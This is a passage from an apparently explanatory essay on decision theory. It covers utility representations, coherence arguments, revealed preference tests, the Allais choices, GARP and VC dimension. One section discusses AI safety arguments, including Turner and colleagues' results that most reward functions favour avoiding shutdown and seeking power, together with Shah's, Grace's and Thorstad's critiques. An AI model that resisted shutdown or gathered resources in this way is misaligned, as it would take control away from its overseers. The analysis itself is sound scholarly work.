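*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a position in between. It treats Zynda's numbers as another way of writing down the same beliefs, but holds that some other descriptions that fit the same preferences attribute a different psychology to the agent. One example comes from rank-dependent utility theory, in which an agent distorts probabilities before averaging. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.25 and maximizes expected utility. Ben thinks it is 0.4, but he weights a 0.4 chance of the better outcome at only 0.25 and a 0.6 chance at 0.75. If their utilities are the same, Ann and Ben have the same preferences among all acts whose results depend only on whether it rains. But they disagree about how likely rain is, and a good forecast would change their probabilities by different amounts.

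### Utility as a summary of preferences

Many economists would find nothing troubling in these examples, because they regard utility as only a summary of preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls the same view of probabilities constructivism. A realist thinks the traveller bets on rain partly because she is confident it will rain, whereas a constructivist thinks that calling her confident is a way of describing how she bets.

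On this view, no hidden beliefs or desires could make Holmes's numbers wrong, but utilities no longer explain choices. "She chose Rome because it had the highest utility" means only that her choice of Rome fits the pattern of her other preferences. Likewise, the advice to maximize expected utility is just advice to satisfy the axioms.

A summary can still predict what an agent will do if the pattern continues. Meacham and Weisberg note that one could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. This representation predicts quite well how the machine will respond to a request for $50, but not what it will do when the fire alarm goes off. Likewise, only experiments can show whether the utilities that researchers infer from a language model's answers influence anything else the model does.

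### Describing outcomes more finely

To infer behaviour from a utility function, one also has to know what counts as an outcome, which the axioms leave open. Broome's man, who prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home, has cyclic preferences only if home is the same outcome each time. If it isn't, he can rank his options without a cycle:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
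2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

Transitivity now implies that he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down mountaineering. But nobody can test this by offering him a choice between the two, because the alternative has to be Rome in the first case and mountaineering in the second.

The same move can excuse any choices that look inconsistent, since they at least happen at different times. Sometimes this is common sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up where she started, with less money, but the airline has not money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

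Broome would limit this move much as Gustafsson does for money pumps, by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Relying on a judgement about what is rational may be acceptable in a theory of how people ought to choose. It helps much less in predicting what a machine will do, since a machine's preferences might depend on the day of the week whether or not that is rational.

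### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximizing expected utility does not imply pursuing goals. In his argument, outcomes are described as finely as possible, so each one is a complete history of everything the agent observes and does. Whatever the agent does, it maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all others.

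The construction also works if chance affects what the agent observes. Suppose the agent follows a program that determines its action after every possible partial history. We assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the agent always takes the action its program selects, and 0 to the rest. By following its program, the agent gets an expected utility of 1, which is the highest possible.

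A robot that only twitches is therefore an expected utility maximizer. It doesn't gather resources or stop people from switching it off. If it breaks down, the resulting history still has a utility of 1. By contrast, a capable robot that tried to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories could violate the axioms. But the agent's behaviour cannot reveal a violation, because the agent never faces the same choice twice if each option includes everything that came before. The utility function is also useless for prediction, since we can't write it down until we know what the agent will do.

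Shah concluded that the arguments for the axioms do not show that advanced AI systems will have goals, and that those who expect goals need the further premise that the system cares about how the world turns out. He did not conclude that such systems will lack goals.

One reply is that training will make this premise true. Developers usually grade a system by its results, such as whether its code runs, so training would remove a tendency to go round in circles even if that tendency scored well on some strange utility function. This is a good reason to expect systems that pursue goals, but it depends on how people train AI and not on any representation theorem.

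Another reply is to call an agent goal-directed only if a utility function is the best way to predict it. It is easier to predict a chess program by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code. The twitching robot is easier to predict by assuming it will twitch again than by using any utility function. Shah objects that the best way to predict something depends on how much the observer knows. Many people predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted things, but that is no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. Using the shortest program that predicts the system as the standard would remove the dependence on the observer, but it is an open question which advanced systems would then count as goal-directed.

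### Pressure on inner preferences

Grace accepts that an agent can be coherent whatever it does, but argues that the pressure to become coherent can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. Her main point is that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evening-only access, although the $5 membership had no such restriction. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But suppose it actually wants better memberships and lower prices, and weighs the two differently from one deal to the next. Then it is wasting money by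 its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace illustrates inner preferences with two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we should expect the second to drive off once its passengers settle their argument.

Grace also expects an agent's preferences to change little as it becomes more coherent. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin or perform a particular series of twitches. Once its exchange rate is settled, it stops undoing its own work, much as a company does when it stops alternating between chief executives with opposing plans. Grace infers that agents generally become more goal-directed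 as they become more coherent.

The argument works only if the agent already has inner preferences, and if they concern ordinary things such as money. Anyone who thinks that preferences only summarize choices cannot use it, because the twitching robot's choices are already consistent. Inner preferences can also be odd without being inconsistent. Grace agrees that an agent has no internal reason to change if it values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Its owner might have a reason to change it if he wouldn't trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on a Tuesday himself.

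Even where the pressure exists, it may be weak. Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which she also wrote, lists conditions under which an agent would reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
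- It treats the loss as a reason to change, and does not conclude that losing money must be good because every trade was.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

Grace's argument therefore gives some reason to expect an agent with rough goals to pursue them more consistently over time, but nobody knows how strong that reason is.

### Counting utility functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what most utility functions would lead an agent to do. Their agent moves between finitely many states, each with a reward, and always acts optimally for those rewards. Suppose it can either shut down or enter one of three rooms, and must then stay there permanently. There are 24 ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the four final states. Shutting down is best in 6 of them, and entering a room is best in the other 18.

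The general proof relies on swaps of this kind. Whenever shutting down is best, swapping its reward with a room's makes that room best, so at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. With three rooms there are three such swaps, which raises the bound to three-quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves a bound of this size for a similar toy example. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying at once the best choice for Pac-Man.

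Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions. They prove that, given suitable symmetries, most rearrangements of the rewards give a state with more options at least as much power as one with fewer. They conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

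Turner later showed that the results change if utility attaches to histories instead of states. In a smaller version of his example, an agent presses a red or a green button three times, and a screen shows each press. But if the first press is red, the screen goes dark for good. One display is therefore possible after a red first press and four after a green one. If utility depends only on what the screen shows, and the five displays have different utilities, pressing red first is best in one-fifth of the ways to assign those utilities to the displays.

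Now suppose that utility also depends on which buttons the agent presses. Different presses then produce different histories even when the screen is dark, so four histories follow a red first press and four follow a green one. Exactly half of the arrangements favour each first press, so the tendency to keep the screen on disappears. This agrees with Shah's argument, which uses histories that include the agent's actions.

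The tendency to keep options open therefore depends on assuming that the agent cares about the states it reaches or what it observes, not about its actions as such. Reading the result as a prediction also requires assuming that the share of rearrangements is evidence about which utility functions real agents are likely to have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the rearrangements are not all equally likely. Turner has since warned against treating the reward function used in training as the trained system's goal.

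Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 27 states and there are still three rooms, the best final state is in Dreamland in 90% of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep, and developers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being switched off, but then we can't predict its choice from the number of states.

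Thorstad's other example is a man who helps an old woman across the street. He could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of these crimes. This does not mean that he might easily have had such values, or that thinking of another crime makes him more likely to commit one. Keeping options open also helps an agent that wants to save whales, so even a strong tendency to keep them open would not show that an agent means harm.

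Thorstad is right that a share of rearrangements is not a probability. To turn it into one, we would need to know how training selects among possible goals. Training on many different tasks might favour keeping options open because that helps with most of them, while training that rewards a system for accepting shutdown might discourage it.

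## What a finite set of choices can refute

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from an agent's ranking of infinitely many pairs of lotteries. Anyone who studies a real agent has a finite list of choices, perhaps a few dozen. Economists call such a list rationalizable if at least one preference relation that the theory being tested allows could have produced it. A theory can be false of an agent even if every list of choices the agent ever makes is rationalizable, so experiments may be unable to test some parts of utility theory.

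### Forbidden patterns

In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) work out which claims finite data can refute. They treat a theory of preference as a class of possible preference relations. A data set refutes the theory if none of those relations fits all the data. The theory's empirical content is the part of it that finite data could refute, so no experiment can distinguish two theories with the same empirical content, even if one claims more. They prove that a theory's empirical content can always be written as a list of axioms that each forbid some finite pattern of observations.

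Three observations are enough to refute the axiom of transitivity. An agent violates it by strictly preferring Paris to Rome, Rome to the village, and the village to Paris.

A refutation can require many more observations when the cycle is longer. Suppose someone has chosen option 1 over option 2, option 2 over option 3, and so on up to option 100, and then chooses option 100 over option 1. If she has made no other choices, the refutation needs all hundred, because any ninety-nine of them fit a ranking. If an experimenter asks her about every pair of options, three of her choices are enough, because any cycle among strict choices then comes with a cycle of only three options.

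A finite set of choices can refute the claim that some utility function fits them, even though the claim only says that such a function exists. *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017) compares it to "there is a black swan", which no number of white swans can refute. But we can test the utility claim by looking for cycles in the observed preferences, instead of trying infinitely many functions. If no chain of observed preferences that includes a strict one leads back to its starting point, some complete and transitive ranking fits the data, and with finitely many options we can number that ranking to get a utility function.

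Completeness is a claim about every pair of options, so a single counterexample would refute it, but observers may have no way to record one. They would have to record that the agent finds neither X at least as preferable as Y nor Y at least as preferable as X. Most experiments make people choose one option from each pair, so a preferential gap never appears in the data. Missing comparisons do not refute completeness either, because the agent might have made them if asked.

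### Axioms with no content of their own

If a finite set of choices is consistent with complete and transitive preferences, it can't refute separability, the countable-set condition for a utility function, because we can always score the finitely many options in the data in order of preference.

Continuity by itself is just as hard to refute. It requires only that a small enough chance of a bad outcome be acceptable. A traveller who refuses a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, and then a one-in-a-billion chance, might still accept one in a trillion. Any finite number of refusals leaves smaller chances that she has not been offered.

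Even when we add the other axioms, her choices cannot show that she gives safety absolute priority. Suppose that whenever two trips in the data differ in their chance of a crash, they differ by at least one in a billion. Then an ordinary expected utility maximizer makes all the same choices if its utilities are 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome, 0 for the village and −2 billion for a crash. The extra risk always lowers its expected utility by at least 2, and a better destination raises it by at most 1. So finite data cannot distinguish an agent that treats an outcome as infinitely bad from one that treats it as extremely bad.

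Dale describes a similar situation in physics. If some smooth motion fits a finite set of measured positions, velocities and accelerations, then some force law can account for them, so these measurements cannot refute the framework of Newtonian mechanics. But if we add the hypothesis that no force acts on a particle, two positions determine the line it must move along, and a third position off that line refutes the hypothesis.

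### Content that appears only in combination

Two axioms together can rule out a pattern that neither rules out alone. Suppose birdwatchers in a park can record that a swan has a leg ring, but can never be sure that it has none. Nothing they record can refute "every swan has a ring". They can refute "no black swan has a ring", but only by seeing a ring on a black swan. Together, the two claims imply that the park has no black swans, so one black swan refutes the combination even if nobody saw its legs. Chambers and colleagues give an abstract example of this form, and prove that combinations gain content in this way only when at least one of the claims goes beyond its own empirical content.

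Completeness can gain content like this. An example by Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, concerns someone who chooses which fruit to eat today and which of two meal plans, x and y, to follow from tomorrow. She makes four choices:

- An apple and then x over a banana and then y.
- A banana and then x over an apple and then y.
- Cherries and then y over a dragonfruit and then x.
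- A dragonfruit and then y over cherries and then x.

These choices contain no cycle. But suppose her preferences are also stationary, meaning that adding the same fruit to the start of both plans never changes how she ranks them. If she finds y at least as good as x, her preferences form a cycle, because "apple, x" is better than "banana, y", which is at least as good as "banana, x", which is better than "apple, y", which is at least as good as "apple, x". If she finds x at least as good as y, the choices with cherries and dragonfruit produce a cycle in the same way.

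She therefore cannot have complete, transitive and stationary preferences, although nobody asked her to compare x and y directly. If she has a preferential gap between the two plans, neither cycle arises. So her choices refute the combination of completeness, transitivity and stationarity, although forced choices could never refute completeness alone.

### Strict and weak preference

All of this depends on what we can infer from a choice. If choosing X over Y shows only that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, every list of choices is rationalizable, because an agent that is indifferent between all options could have made them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) likewise point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits anything a consumer buys.

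One solution is to treat every choice as a strict preference, as Lim and Strzalecki do. This makes the theory refutable, but it can produce false refutations. Someone who is indifferent between three holidays and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Another solution is to assume that people want more of something, such as money or goods, which rules out total indifference.

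### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais's example from 1953 has two questions. One offers a choice between A and B, and the other a choice between C and D:

| Lottery | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

People usually choose A and D, because B adds a small risk of getting nothing, whereas C and D will probably yield nothing anyway.

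No utility function fits these answers. If we subtract B's probabilities from A's, we get (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10) for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Subtracting D's from C's gives exactly the same numbers. The difference in expected utility is therefore the same in both questions:

0.11u($1 million) − 0.10u($5 million) − 0.01u(nothing).

Choosing A requires this number to be positive, and choosing D requires it to be negative.

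Yet a computer program that checked the two answers against each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms separately would find no violation. The answers contain no cycle. Independence applies only if one pair of lotteries comes from the other by mixing in a third lottery, which is not true of these two pairs. Both pairs instead come from a choice that nobody asked about, between A and a lottery E with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. An 11% chance of A with an 89% chance of $1 million is A, and replacing A with E in that mixture gives B. An 11% chance of A with an 89% chance of nothing is C, and replacing A with E gives D.

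The person's choices of A over B and D over C already conflict under independence, so the experimenter doesn't need to ask her to choose between A and E. If asked, she would violate independence either way. Choosing A would conflict with her choice of D over C, and choosing E would conflict with her choice of A over B.

A preferential gap between A and E would not make her choices consistent with the axioms, although a gap did so for the person with the meal plans. An even mixture of A and D is the same lottery as an even mixture of B and C, so independence and transitivity would require her to prefer that lottery to itself, even if her preferences are incomplete.

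She could still say that the table misdescribes the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse for her than getting nothing when that was likely whichever option she chose. If we count these as different outcomes, her answers fit expected utility. For example, we can assign 0 to ordinary nothing, 1 to $1 million, 1.2 to $5 million and −2 to nothing with regret. So her answers refute expected utility only if we assume that "nothing" is the same outcome in both questions.

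### Fishburn's condition

For longer lists of choices, Lim and Strzalecki use a test that Fishburn published in 1975. For each choice, we subtract the probabilities of the rejected lottery from those of the chosen one to get a list of numbers called a vector. We then multiply each entry by the utility of its outcome and add the results to get the expected utility the agent gained by choosing that lottery over the other. A utility function fits the data if this gain is positive for every choice.

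Fishburn's condition is that no weighted average of the vectors is zero in every entry, where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. These averages form the vectors' convex hull, and the choices fit expected utility exactly when the zero vector lies outside it.

If some average of the vectors is zero, the same average of the gains is zero for every utility function, so the gains cannot all be positive. Conversely, suppose zero lies outside the hull, and let w be the point of the hull closest to zero. If we use the entries of w as utilities, every choice has a positive gain. If some choice had a zero or negative gain, moving a little way from w towards its vector would reach a point of the hull closer to zero than w.

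The Allais answers give the vectors (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10) and (0.01, −0.11, 0.10), whose average is zero, so the answers fail the test. If someone chooses A and C, both her choices give the first vector, so the hull is that single point, and its entries are utilities that fit her choices. These utilities make $5 million the worst outcome, but utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million fit equally well.

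Finding weights that make the average zero, or showing that none exist, is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly even for long lists of choices. Checking axioms directly takes much longer, because an axiom about several choices applies to them in any order and in either direction. Ten choices already allow about 3.7 billion arrangements.

### Why pairs of choices are not enough

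The axioms do have the advantage of being easier to interpret than a convex hull. Strong independence, Lim and Strzalecki's rule for pairs of lotteries with parallel differences, detects every conflict between two choices, including the Allais answers. But three choices can conflict even if any two of them are compatible. Suppose someone makes these choices:

1. $1 million for certain over a 50% chance of $3 million.
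2. A 20% chance of $3 million over a 50% chance of $1 million.
3. $3 million over nothing.

If receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving $3 million has utility 1, choice 1 requires $1 million to have a utility above 0.5, and choice 2 requires it to be below 0.4, so no utility function fits all three choices. Without choice 3, the other two fit someone who prefers less money to more, with utilities of 0 for nothing, −0.45 for $1 million and −1 for $3 million. Dropping choice 1 or choice 2 also removes the conflict.

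Lim and Strzalecki's more general axiom, *k*-strong independence, covers such cases. It applies when an agent has made *k* − 1 choices and the vector for choosing one further lottery over another is a sum of non-negative multiples of the vectors for those choices. The agent must then prefer the first of these two lotteries to the second. In the example, ten times the vector for choice 1 plus twenty times the vector for choice 2 equals the vector for choosing nothing over $3 million. Anyone who makes choices 1 and 2 must therefore prefer nothing to $3 million.

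They prove that a list of *n* choices fits expected utility if and only if it satisfies *n*-strong independence. If the lotteries have only *m* different outcomes between them, and *m* is smaller than *n*, it is enough to check *m*-strong independence. With three outcomes, for example, if a list of a thousand choices conflicts with expected utility, then some three of those choices already do. This is because adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference, so we can represent each utility function as a point in a plane. Each choice rules out half of the plane and leaves a convex region. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite number of convex regions in a plane share a point, then all of them share a point.

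Choice 3 shows only a preference for more money, which most economists would assume without asking. They can build this assumption into Fishburn's test by adding a vector for each pair of prizes, as if the person had chosen the larger one. Much of what they can refute may depend on such additions. Lim and Strzalecki simulated agents that distort probabilities and had them answer 749,700 pairs of questions. For one agent, with a distortion selected to produce many conflicts, 2,702 pairs of answers were inconsistent with expected utility and a preference for more money. None of these pairs violated strong independence, and in only 98 did the agent choose a lottery that was plainly worse in money terms. The rest were inconsistent only with the two requirements combined.

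A conflict is possible only if the questions' vectors are related in a particular way. Lim and Strzalecki show that this almost never happens when experimenters draw the prizes at random.

### Five horses

Theories of belief have the same gap between axioms and finite data. Suppose a bettor ranks every set of horses in a five-horse race by how likely it is to contain the winner. De Finetti's axioms require this ranking to be complete and transitive. No set may rank below the empty set, and the full set must rank above it. Adding the same horse to two sets that both lack it must not change their order. According to *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014), de Finetti conjectured that every ranking that obeys these axioms matches some assignment of probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg published a five-state counterexample in 1959.

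We can construct a ranking of their kind by giving horses a, b, c, d and e weights of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and ranking sets of horses by total weight. Among sets with no horse in common, there are exactly four ties. The bettor breaks them as follows:

| Less likely | More likely | Weight of each set |
|---|---|---|
| d | a, c | 6 |
| b, c | a, d | 7 |
| a, e | c, d | 11 |
| a, c, d | b, e | 12 |

He breaks a tie the same way when the same horse is added to both sets. No three sets have the same weight, so breaking the ties cannot create a cycle, and the ranking obeys all of de Finetti's axioms.

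But no probabilities match it. Each horse appears equally often in the two columns of sets, so the probabilities on the left must add up to the same total as those on the right. The totals can't be equal if every set on the right is more probable than the one beside it. We can use Fishburn's condition to detect conflicts in the same way, by looking for a combination in which everything cancels out.

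Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the conditions missing from de Finetti's axioms. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) states their theorem that a ranking fits some probability function if and only if it satisfies an infinite series of cancellation conditions, which forbid longer and longer lists like the bettor's. De Finetti's axioms guarantee a fit when there are fewer than five horses, but the required conditions get longer as the number of horses grows. A result in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) implies that, with ten horses, some rankings satisfy the eighth condition in such a series and fail the ninth.

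Savage avoided these conditions with his continuity axiom, which lets us divide the possible states into events as improbable as we like. By itself, that axiom does not rule out any ranking of five horses. But together with de Finetti's axioms, it implies that some probabilities match the ranking, which rules out the bettor's ranking. An axiom that seems only mathematically convenient can therefore forbid choices that the other axioms allow.

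Psychologists were similarly surprised by solvability, the assumption that we can always adjust one feature of an option, such as a job's salary, until the option is exactly as good as another. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) quotes Duncan Luce and Louis Narens, who had believed weakening this assumption was "largely a technical matter" but later found it was not. It also quotes Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker's remark that continuity's further implications for finite data "are not clearly identified". It therefore seems unsafe to call an axiom harmless before checking which other axioms accompany it.

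### Purchases on a budget

Economists often have data on what people bought and at what prices, rather than on choices between two options. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more, the bundle she buys is revealed preferred to the other. If the other bundle costs strictly less, the preference is strict, since she could have bought it and had money left over. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict.

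Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1 on Monday, and a shopper buys four coffees and one tea for $9. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys one coffee and four teas, again for $9. On each day the other day's bundle would have cost $6, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, and she violates GARP.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximization places on such data. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good explains them all. Dziewulski and colleagues give a proof that constructs the function. For each purchase *t*, with prices pᵗ and bundle xᵗ, one finds a utility level uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ, which serves as the utility of an extra dollar. These numbers must satisfy

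uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ(cost of xˢ at prices pᵗ − cost of xᵗ at prices pᵗ)

for every two purchases *s* and *t*. GARP guarantees that such numbers exist. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ(cost of x at prices pᵗ − cost of xᵗ at prices pᵗ) over all the purchases.

For example, suppose the shopper had bought the two bundles on the opposite days, spending $6 each time. We can set both utility levels to 0 and both values of λ to 1. The utility of *c* coffees and *t* teas is then the smaller of 2*c* + *t* − 6 and *c* + 2*t* − 6. On either day, $6 cannot buy a bundle with a utility above 0, and the bundle she bought has a utility of 0.

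The constructed function is concave because it is the minimum of several straight-line functions. The theorem therefore implies that purchases cannot refute concavity by itself. If they fit any preferences under which a slightly better bundle is always available nearby, they also fit a concave utility function. A shopper may prefer all coffee or all tea to some of each, but no finite list of her purchases from ordinary budgets can prove that she does.

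Concavity has testable implications once we assume expected utility. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 70 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 30 cents. An investor spends $85 on 100 rain tickets and 50 dry tickets. A single purchase can never violate GARP, but this one refutes expected utility with a concave utility function. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, explain that a risk-averse expected utility maximizer holds more money in one state than in another only if a dollar there costs less relative to the state's probability. This investor holds more money if it rains, even though a dollar in that state costs more relative to its probability (70/60 is greater than 30/40).

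The investor's choice doesn't refute expected utility if her utility function need not be concave. She may care mainly about having at least $50 and, if possible, at least $100. Her $85 isn't enough to guarantee $100 in both wet and dry weather, so she would secure $50 if it is dry and $100 if it rains, which is more likely.

When the probabilities are unknown, a single purchase no longer refutes risk-averse expected utility, but two purchases can. In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) give an axiom that a finite set of purchases satisfies if and only if some probabilities and a concave utility function for money explain it. Suppose that on Monday rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets 30 cents, and an investor buys 100 rain tickets and 90 dry ones. On Tuesday, with the prices reversed and less to spend, she buys 50 rain tickets and 60 dry ones. The tickets sold on both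 days are for the weather on the same later day, and she has learned nothing new about it. A risk-averse investor would buy more of the more expensive ticket on Monday only if she thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, she must think on Tuesday that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single set of probabilities can explain both purchases.

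Her purchases satisfy GARP, because Monday's bundle would have cost $84 on Tuesday, when she spent $51. They also fit a model in which the value of money depends on the weather. For instance, she may need a basic sum more urgently if it stays dry but have more use for additional money if it rains.

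## How the selection of questions shapes the result

Suppose a researcher asks someone to choose between two holidays 45 times, and finds that complete and transitive preferences fit all the answers. If the questions were all the possible pairs from a list of ten holidays, this is strong evidence that the person has such preferences. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would have only about a one-in-ten-million chance of fitting them, because just 10! of the 2⁴⁵ possible sets of answers match a ranking. But if the researcher used 90 holidays and put each of them in only one pair, the result is no evidence of them, because a ranking that puts the 45 chosen holidays above the 45 rejected ones will fit any set of answers.

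Answers can contain a cycle only if some of the questions form a loop, such as A or B, B or C, and C or A. Without a loop, no number of questions can reveal a cycle. Consistent answers support a theory only to the extent that the agent could have given answers that contradict it.

### Questionnaires that cannot refute a theory

Basu and Echenique imagine a theorist, Alice, who wants to prove her theory right, and a sceptical journal editor, Bob. Alice can't tamper with her subject's answers, but she picks the questions, so Bob suspects that any answers would have fitted her theory. She can reassure him by asking so many questions that, whichever ones she picked, some possible answers would contradict her theory.

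The number of questions Alice needs depends on the theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of questions that someone can choose so that every possible set of answers fits the theory. If the VC dimension is 10, every questionnaire with 11 questions has at least one set of answers that would refute the theory. The theory that preferences are complete and transitive has an infinite VC dimension, because Alice can ask about any number of pairs that share no options, and any answers will fit the theory.

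Some unhelpful questions are harder to spot. Suppose Alice's theory is that everyone has an ideal room temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it on either side. Someone who prefers 16°C to 18°C and 22°C to 20°C refutes this, because the ideal would have to be both below 18°C and above 20°C. But suppose Alice asks people to choose between 16°C and 26°C, between 18°C and 24°C, and between 20°C and 22°C. Any answers fit her theory, because we can rank the outermost pair lowest, the next pair above it and the innermost pair highest. She can add as many such pairs as she likes, so this theory also has an infinite VC dimension. Basu and Echenique give it as an example of a theory with a finite VC dimension, but this slip does not affect their main results.

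Those results concern agents that are neutral towards risk, so only their beliefs are unknown. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains, another pays $1 if it stays dry, and each costs 40 cents. An expected utility maximizer refuses the rain ticket only if its probability of rain is below 0.4, and refuses the dry ticket only if that probability is above 0.6. Refusing both is therefore inconsistent with expected utility, but consistent with max–min expected utility, in which the agent judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of several probability functions gives it. An agent whose probabilities of rain range from 0.3 to 0.7 refuses both tickets, and other ranges fit every other combination of answers.

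The difference between the theories grows with the number of states. With ten states, 11 questions are enough for expected utility. Choquet expected utility, in which an agent gives each event a weight but the weights need not add up, requires more than 250. Ten states form 252 sets of five, none of which contains another, so the theory lets the agent give each of these sets any weight from 0 to 1. Alice can ask, for each set, whether the agent prefers $1 if the true state is in that set or 50 cents for certain, and any answers will fit the theory. With 20 states, she could ask more than 180,000 such questions.

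With three or more states, no number of questions is guaranteed to test max–min expected utility. We can plot each probability function over three states as a point in a triangle, and the agent's set of probability functions as a convex region. Suppose Alice marks any number of points on a circle inside the triangle and, for each one, offers a bet whose average payout is negative only under probabilities very close to that point. The agent refuses the bet if its region reaches the point and accepts if the region stays clear of it. Whichever bets the agent refuses, its region could be a polygon with corners at the points for those bets, which stays clear of the other marked points, so every set of answers fits the theory.

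Max–min expected utility can still be refuted, for example by someone who chooses $1 for certain over $2 for certain. The VC dimension describes the questions most favourable to a theory, so if it is infinite, Bob can't rely on the number of questions and has to know how Alice chose them. Alice could also make the dimension finite by making her theory more specific, for example by limiting how many corners the region may have. Allowing any utility function for money, instead of assuming risk neutrality, would raise the dimension of all three theories.

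Asking just enough questions to make a refutation possible is also a weak safeguard. If there are ten states and Alice asks eleven questions, Bob knows only that at least one of the 2,048 possible sets of answers would refute expected utility. The test becomes much stricter as Alice adds questions. With 30 questions, the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that at most about 5% of the possible sets of answers fit expected utility.

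### Random prizes

Letting a computer choose the questions would stop Alice from picking ones that favour her theory, but it can produce a test that nobody can fail. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the computer draws the prizes at random from a continuous range of amounts, the answers fit expected utility with probability one, however many questions there are and whatever the subject chooses.

The reason is much the same as for the 90 holidays. One question might offer a choice between $14.15 for certain and an even chance of $31.42 or $2.71, and the next might involve $8.26, $19.03 and $40.77. No prize appears in more than one question, so we can pick utilities that fit each answer without affecting any other. The Allais choices conflict with expected utility because the same three prizes appear in both questions.

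Lim and Strzalecki checked this on choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries. A random procedure of this kind generated its questions and rounded the amounts, so prizes could in principle recur often enough to allow a violation. Each subject answered every question five times, and the table uses only the questions that a subject answered the same way each time. It covers 2,183 subjects.

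| Theory | Subjects who could have violated it | Subjects who did |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility, with more money always better | 1,024 | 92 |
| The same, with a concave utility function | 2,008 | 616 |

Unless we assume that more money is better, none of the 2,183 subjects could have violated expected utility, so reporting that none did would be uninformative. The assumption makes violations possible by connecting the utilities of different prizes, since $14.15, for example, must then have a lower utility than $14.20. Under this assumption, 92 subjects violated the theory, which is 4% of all subjects but 9% of those whose questions made a violation possible. If we instead use each subject's more frequent answer to each question, 414 of the 2,035 subjects who could have violated the theory did so.

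Lim and Strzalecki add that a machine-learning model trained on such data could not distinguish expected utility from its rivals either. This is true if utility can be any function of money. But a function that fits all the choices may have to jump up and down between nearly equal amounts, and few economists would accept it as a description of anyone. The data can therefore still count against expected utility with a plausible utility function, though they cannot show a pure violation like the Allais choices, which experimenters have to set up deliberately.

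### When more data recover a preference

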